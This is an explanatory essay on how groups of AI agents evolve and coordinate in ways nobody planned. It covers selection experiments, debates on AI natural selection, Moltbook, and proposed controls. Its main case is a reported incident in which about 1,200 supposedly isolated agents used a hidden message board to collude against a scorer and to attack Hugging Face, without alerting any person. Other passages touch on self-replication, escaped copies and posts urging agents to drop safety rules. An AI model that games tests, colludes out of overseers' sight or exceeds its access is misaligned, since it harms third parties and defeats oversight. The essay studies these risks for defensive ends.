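In the market that charged for tokens, selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones, which nobody wanted and the payment rule did not reward. This happened because the agents calculate more accurately when they write out their working, which uses more tokens. Across all 1,751 agents, accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82. By the final rounds, prompts in this market included lines such as "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory".

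The change was quick because the advantage was large. At first, the average agent in the token market spent 309 units per round and earned 100, so it would go bankrupt in the fifth round. An agent that answered in fewer than 100 tokens would never go bankrupt. The useful variants also made up at least 1 in 20 agents at the start, rather than 1 in 10,000. In eight of the ten runs in this market, every agent at the end descended from a single founder, which never happened in the neutral condition.

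The neutral condition is the best part of the design, because rewriting might change the prompts in one direction even without selection. It may have done so here, since accuracy in that condition rose from 38% to 67%, although with ten runs the increase was not statistically significant. The rise in token use in the market that fined mistakes was not clearly different from the neutral condition, so selection may not have caused it. The fall in accuracy in the token market is much more convincing evidence of selection, because rewriting alone seems to have raised accuracy.

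Pilgrim and colleagues call this only a demonstration. They used one model and one kind of problem, switched off the model's extended reasoning, and adjusted some settings after a pilot. A real customer would probably notice that nine answers in ten were wrong. The danger is greater in work that customers can't easily check, such as legal summaries, where an agent that skips the reading may look cheap and competent for months.

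Selection can also spread desirable behaviour. Pilgrim and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, in which agents played a game where they could give to one another. The game ran for ten generations, and the better-performing half of the agents survived each one. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those built on GPT-4o. Selection may not explain all of the change, because the agents knew the rules and devised strategies, and the experiment had no neutral condition.

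### Will selection make AI selfish?

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that commercial competition will meet Lewontin's conditions, because there are many AI systems, some compete better than others, and developers keep and copy the features of those that do well. Natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, and cooperation evolves only in special circumstances, such as between relatives or partners who can return favours. Hendrycks doubts these circumstances would hold for AI systems that surpass people in every kind of thinking. He therefore expects the most selfish and ruthless systems to win, and quickly, because software generations are short.

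Boudry and Friederich replied in 2025 that Lewontin's conditions are only a minimum, so a process can meet them and still differ greatly from evolution in the wild. Wild evolution mostly proceeds by small, undirected changes that pass from parent to offspring, while AI developers borrow ideas from competing systems and make large changes on purpose, with some understanding of the likely effects. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication, in which even ruthless competition can favor gentle animals if the breeder wants them. They do agree with Hendrycks that AI systems more intelligent than people would be very dangerous if they reproduced and competed without human supervision.

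In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. Their examples of ecosystem scenarios include Tierra, a computer simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in it, and then parasites of the parasites. The three researchers think current methods are moving closer to an ecosystem, and they cite the Darwin Gödel Machine as the most innovative example.

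They also consider the domestication of animals a poor reason to expect that people can control AI. Farmers bred animals for traits such as fur colour or milk, which have little to do with whether people can control the animal. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, and people can control animals largely because they have more of that ability than animals do.

Boudry answered in *Domesticated, not feral*, a commentary that PNAS published in July 2026. Boudry's longer essay behind it, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, points out that people set the benchmarks for the Darwin Gödel Machine and that none of its agents reproduced in the wild. Its counterexample on cognitive ability is chess programs, which programmers have selected for skill for decades. They now far surpass every human player but have not become harder to control.

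The chess example shows that skill alone doesn't necessarily make a system hard to control. But a chess program can only use its skill to choose moves. An agent with email, a command line and a budget can use its skill in many more ways, so the example is a better argument for limiting an agent's permissions than for worrying less about agents in general.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare disasters. If an agent fails catastrophically on 1 task in 100,000, a test of 10,000 tasks will miss the fault about 90% of the time. In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry accepts that this carries some risk, but replies that animal breeders also judged by appearances for thousands of years without understanding genetics. That is true,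 but misjudging one dog usually left a breeder with only one dangerous animal, whereas a developer may release a misjudged model to millions of users.

Deception is another point of dispute. Müller and colleagues say it gives AI systems leverage over people, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry replies that a language model only reproduces the appearance of deception from its training text, since whether a deception succeeds has no effect on the model's future copies. The difference matters less in practice than in theory, because a false report misleads a company's manager either way. It matters more for predicting how common deception will become. Deception will spread if deceptive agents leave more copies, but it may become rarer if developers notice it and retrain the model.

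Müller and colleagues cite two studies when discussing how close the danger is. In one, AI systems copied themselves without being explicitly told to. In the other, models exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. Müller and colleagues acknowledge that this copying did not result from evolution. It would not be enough to start evolution either, because exact copies provide no variation. For the same reason, Boudry and Friederich regard most computer viruses as at best marginal cases of natural selection. An agent that can copy itself and rewrite its own code would be much closer to meeting all three conditions.

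Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents, and Boudry thinks some AI will probably "go feral" eventually. He expects a long contest with no permanent winner, like the one between computer viruses and the people who fight them. But his own paper with Friederich weakens this comparison, because if most viruses don't mutate, decades of experience with them are a fairly poor guide to software that does.

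### Thousands of breeders, or an ecosystem?

The two sides disagree most directly about what happens when many people choose among AI variants. In a passage that Boudry quotes, Müller and colleagues say that users, hobbyists and competitors all shape which freely available models and agents succeed, a process that looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology". A developer may select for docility, but a platform may then select for addictive content, and criminals for skill at attack. Boudry answers that thousands of people bred medieval crops and dogs without any central plan, often without realising it. He adds that different aims make it less likely that all AI will evolve towards one type, such as a selfish one. The *Reply to Boudry* does not address this argument.

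Customers' different aims cancel out only where they conflict. Suppose agents vary in how often they ask a person for approval. If half of all customers copy the agents that ask less often 4% more than other agents, and the other half copy them 4% less, there is no overall trend as long as everyone chooses from the same pool. If the second half has no preference, the agents that ask less often have an average advantage of 2% and grow from 1 in 10,000 to half the population in about 465 generations. Customers who otherwise disagree may well share a mild preference for agents that interrupt them less.

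If customers choose from separate pools, different types of agents evolve side by side, more like Boudry's dog breeds. This makes it unlikely that every agent becomes dangerous, but one dangerous type might be enough to cause serious harm.

The history of domestication is also less reassuring about human control than it sounds. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025) note in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* that domestic species arose from a wider range of interactions, though people commonly think of them as a human achievement and under human control. A species can therefore be domestic without anyone directing its evolution.

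Accuracy in the simulated market fell to 10%, and the label we give the process doesn't change that result. Boudry could call it breeding because people wrote the payment rule. Müller and colleagues could call it a small ecosystem because nobody looked at the agents before copying them or asked for wrong answers. Pilgrim and colleagues say both that selection emerged from the market and that the design resembles an evolutionary program with an economic measure of fitness.

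A more useful test is whether people decide which variants to copy, and whether they can see the traits that matter when they do. Someone who downloads a modified model is choosing it, so Boudry is right that this is not blind selection. But a person who compares only price and speed has no more influence over the model's honesty than the simulated market had over accuracy. Today's trade in models and agents seems closer to breeding by many people who check too little than to an ecosystem. It would fully become an ecosystem once agents could spread without anyone choosing them. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that Müller and colleagues want control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete, a much stricter standard than most breeding has met.

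### Is the number of agents the problem?

Evolution requires a population of variants, but the agents don't have to divide up work. The agents in the simulated market never communicated or traded. Each solved the whole problem alone, and they were connected only by the rule for removing and copying them. Monolithic assistants could evolve the same way if a company ran 20 versions and kept replacing the least profitable. The Darwin Gödel Machine also consists of many agents that don't work as a team.

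A team that does divide up work need not evolve at all. In the strict build of the company's system, every new reader is an exact copy of a specification that only a named engineer can change. Even with hundreds of readers, selection has no variation to act on. The system can still evolve through the engineer, who acts as the breeder. If she looks only at scores and approves the highest-scoring version, the process is not very different from the simulated market, even though a person signs each change.

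The number of copies matters when copying is inaccurate, because each new copy is another chance for a harmful change to appear. This counts somewhat against bounded systems, because companies would copy small, cheap agents most often. More agents also give a useful but harmful variant more chances to survive its first few generations.

The risk therefore comes mainly from copying that people don't supervise, or supervise only by checking a score, and having many agents increases it. The company could run a thousand exact copies of its reader without any of them evolving, although they would all share any flaw. Ten coders could evolve within weeks if a program kept replacing the least productive coder's instructions with an altered version of the most productive one's.

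## Have groups of agents developed behaviour that nobody planned?

The agents in the simulated market could not exchange messages. When agents can, a group may pick up habits and projects that none of its members started with, even if nobody copies or alters any agent. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes seven factors that make trouble in groups more likely. Three of them directly concern unplanned behaviour: destabilising dynamics, selection pressures and emergent agency.

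### What would count as evidence

Groups of agents can become unstable when the agents keep adapting to one another and their adjustments amplify each other. On 6 May 2010 the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, while trading ran at almost eight times the previous day's volume. Later studies concluded that high-frequency trading programs contributed to the crash by exploiting temporary imbalances, but did not cause it. A group's behaviour can also cycle, become chaotic, or change abruptly after a small outside disturbance. Q-learning, a standard method by which a program learns from rewards, finds the best strategy for a lone agent under modest conditions, but may never settle on one when several agents use it against each other. To test whether an instability comes from agents adapting to each other, an experimenter could repeat the run with only one agent still adapting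 and see whether the instability disappears.

Selection pressures favour some variants over others. They include training, which reinforces whatever earns a reward, and users' choices among products. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* adds that selection can act on ideas as well as on agents, so a trick may spread through a group even if the agents themselves stay the same. Competition can also produce skills that nobody asked for. For example, agents trained on a simulated game of hide and seek learned to use objects as tools. Researchers could test for selection by counting each variant over time and comparing the counts with a neutral condition like the one in the simulated market.

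Emergent agency means that a group has abilities or goals that no member has. For example, a termite colony can build a mound that no single termite could. Calling the mound the colony's goal is only a way of predicting what the colony will do, and *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* uses "goal" in the same sense for AI. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which moderation bots each try to raise engagement or filter out unpopular posts, and together push a social network's users towards one political view.

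A group doesn't show emergence just by doing more work. A hundred agents that each answer ten questions produce a thousand answers, but this gives the group no new ability. A group would show an emergent ability if it completed a task that a single agent failed with the same total budget. It would show an emergent goal if its members regularly gave up their own objectives for something the whole group was pursuing. In 2025, emergence was the only one of the seven factors without a case study, because the researchers knew of no example among advanced AI agents.

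### Twenty-four agents choose a letter

The best controlled evidence concerns conventions, which are arbitrary patterns that people follow because everyone else does, such as driving on the left. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether groups of language models form conventions without being told to.

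In each step, a program picked two of 24 agents at random and asked each to choose a letter from the same list of ten. Both agents gained points if the letters matched and lost the same amount if they didn't. Each agent saw a record of its last five turns, with both players' letters, the result and its own score. The instructions never mentioned a group, so an agent had a reason to match its partner but no reason to seek agreement across the group.

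Even so, groups of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents each settled on a single letter by the fifteenth round, while groups of the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 agents also reached a consensus, as did groups that could choose from all 26 letters.

When the groups could choose any letter of the alphabet, they settled on A, because individual agents overwhelmingly started with it. When the choice was limited to ten letters that didn't include A, single Claude and Llama 2 agents showed no significant preference on their first turn, but their groups still settled on some letters much more often than others.

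The researchers traced this to how agents respond to mixed experiences. In a version with only two letters, M and Q, an agent that succeeded on its first turn kept its letter 99.4% of the time, and one that failed switched 97.3% of the time. Neither letter had an advantage at that point, but M did by the third turn. After one pair of failures, agents chose M next 84.8% of the time, but after the same pair with the letters swapped, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time.

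Random pairing magnifies any such difference because agents repeat choices that succeed. If 55% of agents choose M, both partners choose M in about 30% of pairs ($0.55^2$) and both choose Q in about 20% ($0.45^2$), so M accounts for about 60% of the successes.

Flint Ashery and colleagues' conclusion that a collective bias can emerge among individually unbiased agents is slightly too strong. Each agent responds unevenly to past failures, and a tester could find this by giving one agent the right history. Many developers would test an agent with an empty memory and miss it. The first-turn test may also have missed a small preference in Llama 2, since chance alone would produce a result that uneven only about one time in ten.

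The researchers then tried to overturn a settled convention. They gave every agent a record of five successes with one letter, and introduced a few committed agents that always chose the other letter. The group stayed mixed if there were too few committed agents, but above a critical number, everyone else switched to their letter. In earlier theoretical models, the critical share was 10% to 40% of a group. Experiments with people suggest it is about 25%, which would be six agents in a group of 24.

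The share of committed agents needed to overturn a group's choice of letter depended on the language model, and was larger when the group favoured that letter. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli point out that groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. A company therefore can't assume that a few faulty agents won't change what the rest do.

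In their reply, Flint Ashery and colleagues respond to Christopher Barrie and Petter Törnberg, who had argued that models may recognise the game from their training text and reproduce the ending they have read about. When they asked several models whether they faced one player or a whole population, the models always answered one player. The textbook advice for two players is to stick with the first letter that works. If the agents had followed it rigidly, different pairs would have stuck with different letters and the group would never have agreed. Agents reproducing a known ending also wouldn't have given way to a stubborn minority. The reply makes a convincing case that the agents weren't just reproducing an ending, though it can't show that training text plays no part. The question hardly matters for a company, since a habit that agents picked up from a textbook is just as unplanned.

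The agents in this game were about as limited as Meyerson and colleagues' puzzle solvers. They knew nothing about the group, remembered five turns, and could send only one letter from a fixed list. The group still formed a convention, but it was harmless because no group could settle on anything outside the list.

Strict forms would have the same strength and the same weakness in the company's system. Suppose the price field accepts any number, and the reader and the planner start using 0 to mean "no price found". Every message would still be valid, but the billing program would charge the customer nothing. Agents can only form a habit like this if they have a memory that lasts between tasks, so the strict build should largely avoid it.

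### How much of Moltbook was a society?

Moltbook, the social network whose name Wang and colleagues borrowed for their impossibility argument, opened in late January 2026. It resembles the discussion site Reddit, except that people can take part only through an AI assistant. In *Agents in the Wild*, Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026) analysed nine days of activity by 27,269 agents, which wrote 137,485 posts and 345,580 comments.

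Within five days the agents were writing about government and trade, and some had a religion called Crustafarianism, with five tenets and a lobster god. The researchers detected these themes by keyword, so they counted a post about voting as governance even if the agents weren't governing anything. The main Crustafarian community had 51 subscribers.

The replies suggest that the agents formed little of a society, despite what they wrote. Of all comments, 88.8% replied to a post rather than to another comment. Only 4.1% of the 148,273 pairs of agents that interacted did so in both directions. Nearly half the communities fell silent within an hour of their creation. The agents that wrote most about consciousness and autonomy interacted with 38% fewer agents than the group just below them.

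Brach, Beltoft and colleagues (2026) collected many more comments for *The Moltbook Files*, 2.2 million from the first 12 days. They found chains of up to 31 nested replies, while Zhang and colleagues had found no more than four, so the smaller dataset probably missed some real conversations. But most engagement in the larger dataset was still directly with the original post, and the share was higher than on Reddit, where it is about 60%.

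It is harder to tell whether this behaviour came from the agents or their owners. An owner can tell an agent what to post, and the post looks the same as one the agent came up with. Activity peaked during business hours in Europe and North America, which suggests that people were setting many of the agents to work. Zhang and colleagues also found signs of coordination, such as numbered names, matching hours or identical text, in 13.7% of agents. In the largest case, 136 accounts posted the same cryptocurrency command 2,411 times. One owner with many accounts would produce this pattern, though a more careful owner would avoid leaving such signs. Researchers would need the owners' instructions to separate the agents' contribution from their owners', and neither dataset records them.

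Votes are an even poorer guide. Zhang and colleagues report that posts written to manipulate other agents, for instance by urging them to drop their safety rules, scored six times as high as ordinary ones. But four posts with between 586,000 and 731,000 votes each account for more than half of the manipulative posts' total score, and one agent had publicised a flaw in the voting system. The manipulative posts also drew about twice as many comments as ordinary ones, which those four posts don't explain. Agents complied in 4.9% of the responses, debated the post as philosophy in 17% and warned against it in 7.5%.

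Moltbook could also influence later agents if developers train models on its posts, which would be a form of inheritance. Brach and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on the posts, and its accuracy on one version of TruthfulQA fell from 36.6% to 18.7%. Training on a similar amount of Reddit text lowered accuracy to 21.4%, so most of the drop had little to do with agents.

### Twelve hundred agents that were meant to be alone

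An incident at OpenAI in July 2026 offers better evidence, because investigators could read the agents' instructions and written reasoning. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a practice program using one specified flaw. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 30% to 40% of the tasks were accidentally impossible, and many agents given those tasks began looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for one another.

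By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board. About 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two members of METR's staff and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reconstructed roughly this sequence of events in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

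| July 2026 | Events |
|---|---|
| 8 | An agent with an impossible task asks on the board for help, and over 50 agents join within hours |
| 9 | That agent passes its notes to a newer one, which starts to assign work |
| 10 | An agent posts working login details for Hugging Face |
| 11 | An agent confirms a first way into Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others join the attack |
| 12 | A large share of the agents stop running at the same moment |
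| 13 | Hugging Face shuts out those that remain |

One agent became an orchestrator without anyone appointing it. It was newer than the agent that started the board and had the same task but a much larger budget. It sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active, and the agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work on. Nine of the 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that originated with it. Other agents led the attack on Hugging Face and divided the work into specialised "lanes".

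The agents also developed rules to avoid spoiling each other's work. They named an owner for a shared file and used words such as HOLD and VETO to pause or block an action. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner wasn't answering. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to restore it because only the owner was supposed to change the file. It checked how the group had handled a similar problem, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected.

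The rules did not always work so well. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, then went ahead. On another occasion, an agent asked the board whether it could email an outsider who owned a private dataset. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first apparently dropped the idea.

Some practices spread by imitation. On 9 July an agent set up a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent set up its own, apparently independently, and slowly began to receive messages. Later an agent that had looked at a mailbox of this kind made one that eventually held 124 entries. The idea was copied and varied, and some versions did better than others, which resembles selection among ideas. The evidence is thin, though, because it covers only a few mailboxes and includes no comparison with what chance alone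 would produce. The agents passed on notes and techniques, but Wijk and colleagues do not describe any agent making altered copies of itself, so selection among agents played no visible part.

### Did the group have a goal of its own?

Most surprisingly, agents risked their own tasks for the group. Some experiments could crash the run of the agent that tried them, so coordinators appointed recruiters to find agents with little budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One volunteer still had a very large budget. Another tried to put off its experiment for two hours, but apparently gave in after another agent reminded it of its promise and argued that the result could save hundreds of others. One agent removed its own experiment shortly before finishing because it judged the risk to its task too high.

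An experiment that ends an agent's run is useful only if other agents are still running to use the result. The group could therefore learn things that no single agent could, however large its budget. Wijk and colleagues also judge that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability would probably have missed, but nobody tested this by giving one agent the same total budget.

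It is less clear whether the group had a goal. Cooperation could help every agent with an impossible task to pass it. Many of the volunteers also believed they had already ruined their own chances and had little to lose. But self-interest doesn't explain why agents shared discoveries they couldn't use themselves, or why one with a large budget gave it up. These choices are easier to predict if we treat the board as a collective that was trying to beat the scoring system. If we use "goal" in the modest sense that applies to termites, the incident is a good candidate for the case study that was missing in 2025.

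The agents were also wrong about their main obstacle, an automated scorer that they believed would examine how they had reached their answers. Much of their joint work was an attempt to deceive it, but as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI had no such check. Agents in the AI Village had made a similar mistake when they spent days looking for a contact list that didn't exist, but this shared mistake kept hundreds of agents at work and led some of them to attack another company.

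### Why almost everyone joined

On 11 July, the share of agents on the board that were attacking Hugging Face rose from about 20% to over 90% within hours. This abrupt shift looks like an example of destabilising dynamics, and it resembles Han and colleagues' game, in which one visible success drew in more agents. A feedback loop probably contributed, since each advance gave other agents better tools and more reason to join.

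However, hundreds of copies of one model might instead have read the same news and separately made the same decision. The investigators used an AI tool to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour. It found that 97 hoped to learn about the scorer, while only 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour and 21 mentioned a wish to help their peers. To separate the two explanations, somebody would have to show agents the news without showing them how many others had joined.

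Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few wondered whether it was ethical, but this rarely changed what they did. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. The investigators found at most six agents that considered alerting a person, and none that did. Drexler had expected collusion to be fragile when any participant can expose it, but he made an exception for copies of one model. About 95% of these agents were copies of a single internal OpenAI model.

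Nobody planned the board or the attack, but the agents' readiness to cooperate may have come from training. One researcher noted that the agents had practised working with other agents in certain cases. OpenAI has said that agents were using unsanctioned message boards in training from May onwards. If the boards helped them earn rewards, training would have reinforced the habit, which is a selection pressure in the broad sense. The habit evidently didn't depend on old messages, because OpenAI says it erased an earlier board on 6 July and agents it launched the next evening were exchanging messages again within a day.

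The investigation did not cover how this behaviour arose in training, and it had other limits. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credit. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though the investigators say the text notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. They had about 1,300 records, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied on AI agents to read most of the material. Those agents made errors. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and the investigators acknowledge that they might not have noticed if it had misled them.

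One incident also can't show how often such groups form. If OpenAI launched at least 20,000 agents, no more than 6% of them used the board. Most of the others may never have found it, so the low figure doesn't mean they would have behaved better.

### What the incident means for limited agents

The incident is poor evidence about groups of narrow agents, because these were capable general agents and any of them could take up whatever work was waiting. If the company's document reader found a hidden way to message the coder, the reader still could not run a program, and the coder could open only the customer files that the reader sent it.

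The incident is much better evidence about the effects of links between agents. OpenAI's design depended on each agent being isolated, but a single unplanned channel was enough for 1,200 separate agents to form a group and divide the work among themselves. An engineer who had checked only the intended interfaces would have had no reason to expect this.

One limit did work, though perhaps nobody had set it for that purpose. At about 01:30 on 12 July many of the agents stopped at once, including the most important coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but they think an outside process probably ended the runs, because the agents had not discussed any shared budget limit. Activity had fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face locked out the rest. Long running times had allowed coordinators to work for days, so shorter ones might have kept the projects smaller, but they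 would not have removed what the agents had already written. After 13 July a later set of agents found the board and began using the first set's method of signing messages.

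## What would keep a group of agents within its limits?

Stricter isolation might have prevented the OpenAI incident, but it would do little about an agent that develops bad habits on its own, or about a faulty specification that a company copies a hundred times. Each kind of change needs its own measures, and most of these measures make the group less useful in some way.

In their August 2026 framework, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute list many options for controlling a group of agents run by one organisation. They do not prescribe particular controls, because the right choice depends on how much harm a failure could do and how much a control costs. For each way a group can fail, they offer several controls, some to prevent the failure, some to limit the damage once it has begun, and others to test whether the first two kinds work. One option is to use a fixed workflow instead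 of agents wherever it would do the job. The institute's 2025 report explained why groups need their own governance and how to test them. The 2026 framework adds the controls and covers agents that deal with other organisations, where no company can apply every control by itself.

### Keeping capabilities apart

Agents in a group can combine their permissions when one asks another to do something the first isn't allowed to do. In computer security, the agent that complies is called a "confused deputy". Language models are prone to this because developers generally don't train them to check whether the sender of an instruction has the authority to give it.

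Reid and colleagues suggest that an agent that delegates work should pass on only the permissions the work requires, and that agents should check their authority again at every step that needs special permission. In their example, a company lets a purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on servers. During several days of negotiations, a manager notices that the limit should have been $10,000 and corrects it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. A second check just before the purchase would have stopped it. Automatic checks add little delay, but a job stalls whenever a person has to renew the permission.

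The forms that restrict messages in a bounded system can also prevent misunderstandings. Suppose a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference. If the chatbot forwards the request as free text, the booking agent may assume that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office, and book a business-class seat from the wrong airport. A form with blank fields for the airport and cabin would make the booking agent ask first. Reid and colleagues consider such forms among the most effective technical investments a company can make, although their evidence concerns errors between agents more than deliberate misuse.

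A stronger measure is to keep private data away from the models. The agents work with placeholders for a customer's name or date of birth, and a separate program inserts the real values after checking that the recipient may have them. Tomašev and colleagues cite CaMeL, an existing system that enforces similar rules on where data may flow, even after an attacker has used planted text to take control of the model. Telling a model to be discreet is much less reliable. Reid's team cites a study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of summaries of meetings with several parties, despite explicit instructions to protect it. The study is more than two years old, so current models may do better.

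Replacing names with placeholders does little harm to an agent's work, but replacing information the agent has to reason about does a lot. For example, an agent that sees only a placeholder for a contract price cannot tell whether the price is fair.

### Keeping agents as they were tested

The best-tested measure against harmful self-adaptation is the double check by Mao and colleagues, which greatly reduced harm while barely impairing ordinary work. But it covers only saved skills, and agents also change through what they read and believe.

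To limit the spread of false beliefs among agents, Reid and colleagues recommend labelling each file with its creator and the evidence behind it, and regularly checking important facts against an outside source. In the AI Village, a label would have shown that one of the agents had created the empty contact list. Reid and colleagues do not think any single control would have fully solved the problem. For example, the group already included models from different companies, and the false belief still spread.

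A company also needs to notice when its agents' behaviour has drifted. It can give them the same test jobs every week and compare the results with those from the day of release. If an agent starts to break a rule on 1% of jobs, the company needs about 300 test jobs for a 95% chance of catching at least one violation.

An agent's environment also changes. A booking agent might pass its tests in a market with a handful of other agents, then six months later be competing with dozens for the same few slots. Rerunning the old tests would show whether the agent has changed, but the company would need new ones to learn whether it can still cope with the more crowded market.

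Requiring human approval of every change is less safe than it sounds, because tired reviewers start to approve by reflex. If ten agents each propose 20 changes a day and a proper review takes three minutes, one reviewer needs ten hours a day. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer and slowing the agents down when they exceed it. Software can approve small, reversible changes. A manager can check whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many they catch.

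### Limiting copies and what they inherit

In *Evolvable AI*, Müller and colleagues propose gating replication and reshaping selection. The company in the running example could gate replication by letting only one program start new agents, always from the specification the named engineer has signed. To reshape selection among its ten coders, it could replace the coder that breaks the most rules in an audit instead of the least productive one. The simulated market suggests how much the selection criterion can matter, but a company can select only for traits it knows how to measure.

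When agents are allowed to launch helpers, Reid and colleagues recommend capping how many run at once, limiting their resources and giving each a fixed lifespan. Ordinary software can enforce all three limits even if no one has noticed a problem. But a large or long job may hit the same limits as a runaway one.

Checking each agent separately is not enough if agents can make copies. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, looks for guarantees that cover the whole population of an agent's descendants. Suppose some copies escape the company's control. Let $H_t$ be the number of authorised agents in week $t$ and $U_t$ the number of escaped ones. If each authorised agent produces $c$ escaped copies a week on average, and each escaped copy leaves $b$ successors, then

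$$U_{t+1} = bU_t + cH_t.$$

Suppose the company starts with 1,000 coders, their number grows by 10% a week, and each produces an average of 0.001 escaped copies a week. Monitoring removes escaped copies so quickly that each leaves an average of only half a successor, so every escaped line eventually dies out. After a year there are still about 237 escaped copies, because the 142,000 authorised coders keep producing more. Even if escaped copies left no successors, there would be about 129. Halving the escape rate would halve the original figure of 237. If the company had kept to 1,000 coders, there would be only about two escaped copies at any time.

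Rules that are safe separately can also fail when a company alternates them. In a hypothetical adapted from one of Cadotte's examples, every agent runs for one day. Under the first rule, only coders may launch successors, and each may launch two testers. Under the second, only testers may launch successors, and each may launch two coders. Under either rule alone, the population would die out within two days. If the company starts with one coder under the first rule and then alternates the rules daily, the population can double every day.

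Cadotte's main theorem gives an upper limit on the expected total harm from a population of agents whose rules may change. It combines caps on the growth of the authorised population, the chance of escape each time an agent reproduces, and the harm that each escape adds. In an example with two pools of agents, the upper limit on expected clean-up work is 20 units if the calculation uses each pool's own risk figures, and 80 if it applies the same caps to both.

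These mathematical guarantees depend on their assumptions. To apply them, a company would need evidence about how its agents reproduce and how well its controls work. It would also have to cover every way an agent can leave descendants, including starting a new instance elsewhere or handing over its working notes.

Cadotte also points out that most cells in an animal's body can divide but cannot pass their mutations on to its offspring. In the same way, the company could let working copies of a coder multiply for a large job but forbid them to write to the specification from which later coders start. This would keep a harmful shortcut from lasting beyond the job, though useful discoveries would also be lost unless the engineer saved them.

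### Why partial control can leave resistant agents

A measure that removes most unwanted agents can leave a population that is harder to control. Suppose 100 of 10,000 agents, or 1%, resist a measure completely. The table shows what remains after one use, depending on how many of the other 9,900 the measure removes.

| Share of non-resistant agents removed | Agents left | Resistant share of those left |
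|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,050 | 2% |
| 90% | 1,090 | 9% |
| 99% | 199 | 50% |

If the 199 survivors multiply back to 10,000 in the same proportions, a second use of the measure removes only about half of them, and 99% of those left are resistant. Cadotte points to similar cases in medicine, where antibiotics leave resistant bacteria and chemotherapy leaves drug-tolerant cancer cells.

All three versions leave the same 100 resistant agents, and the strongest measure leaves the fewest agents overall, so a weaker one would not be better. The danger is that the resistant agents can then take over the computing power and customers that the others have lost. A company can prevent this by replacing the agents it removed with exact copies of a tested specification instead of letting the survivors multiply. Nobody can do that for agents that have spread to other people's computers.

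The usual reply is that defenders adapt too. Cadotte cites work by Michod and Roze on how animals evolve new restraints after some cells find ways around the old ones. Human defenders can also study the survivors and design a measure against them, which evolution cannot do. But they have to be quick, because the 199 survivors will be back to 10,000 in less than six weeks if they double every week, or in less than six days if they double every day.

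Defenders can gain time by using two different measures at once. Suppose that 100 agents in a group of 10,000 resist each measure, and that each measure removes 99% of the agents that don't resist it. If resistance to one measure is unrelated to resistance to the other, about four agents survive both, few enough for people to examine individually. If the same 100 agents resist both, about 101 survive, so the second measure adds much less.

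Even this calculation may be too hopeful for agents that can rewrite themselves, because it assumes that resistance is a fixed trait that a few agents happen to have. An agent that knows how a measure works might deliberately get around it, so keeping the details secret from agents may matter more than it does with bacteria.

### Noticing and stopping unplanned cooperation

The most direct way to prevent unplanned cooperation is to let agents communicate only through approved channels and to record their messages. Reid and colleagues also suggest rephrasing the messages in transit, which can destroy many hidden signals, though not all. Rephrasing can also change an instruction, for example by turning "up to £50" into "about £50".

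Agents can coordinate without exchanging messages. Reid's team cites research by Assad and colleagues on German petrol stations, where profit margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. The algorithms couldn't message each other, but each could detect how the others reacted to its prices. To catch this, somebody has to look for patterns in the whole group's behavior, such as prices that keep rising together.

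Tomašev and colleagues want automatic circuit breakers like those in stock markets. The triggers could include a jump in dealings between agents, one group hoarding resources, or a sudden rise in the number of new tools. The breakers would first raise fees or slow connections for the agents involved, and could go as far as pausing all non-essential activity. A breaker that monitored traffic between supposedly isolated agents might have stopped the OpenAI group well before it attacked Hugging Face.

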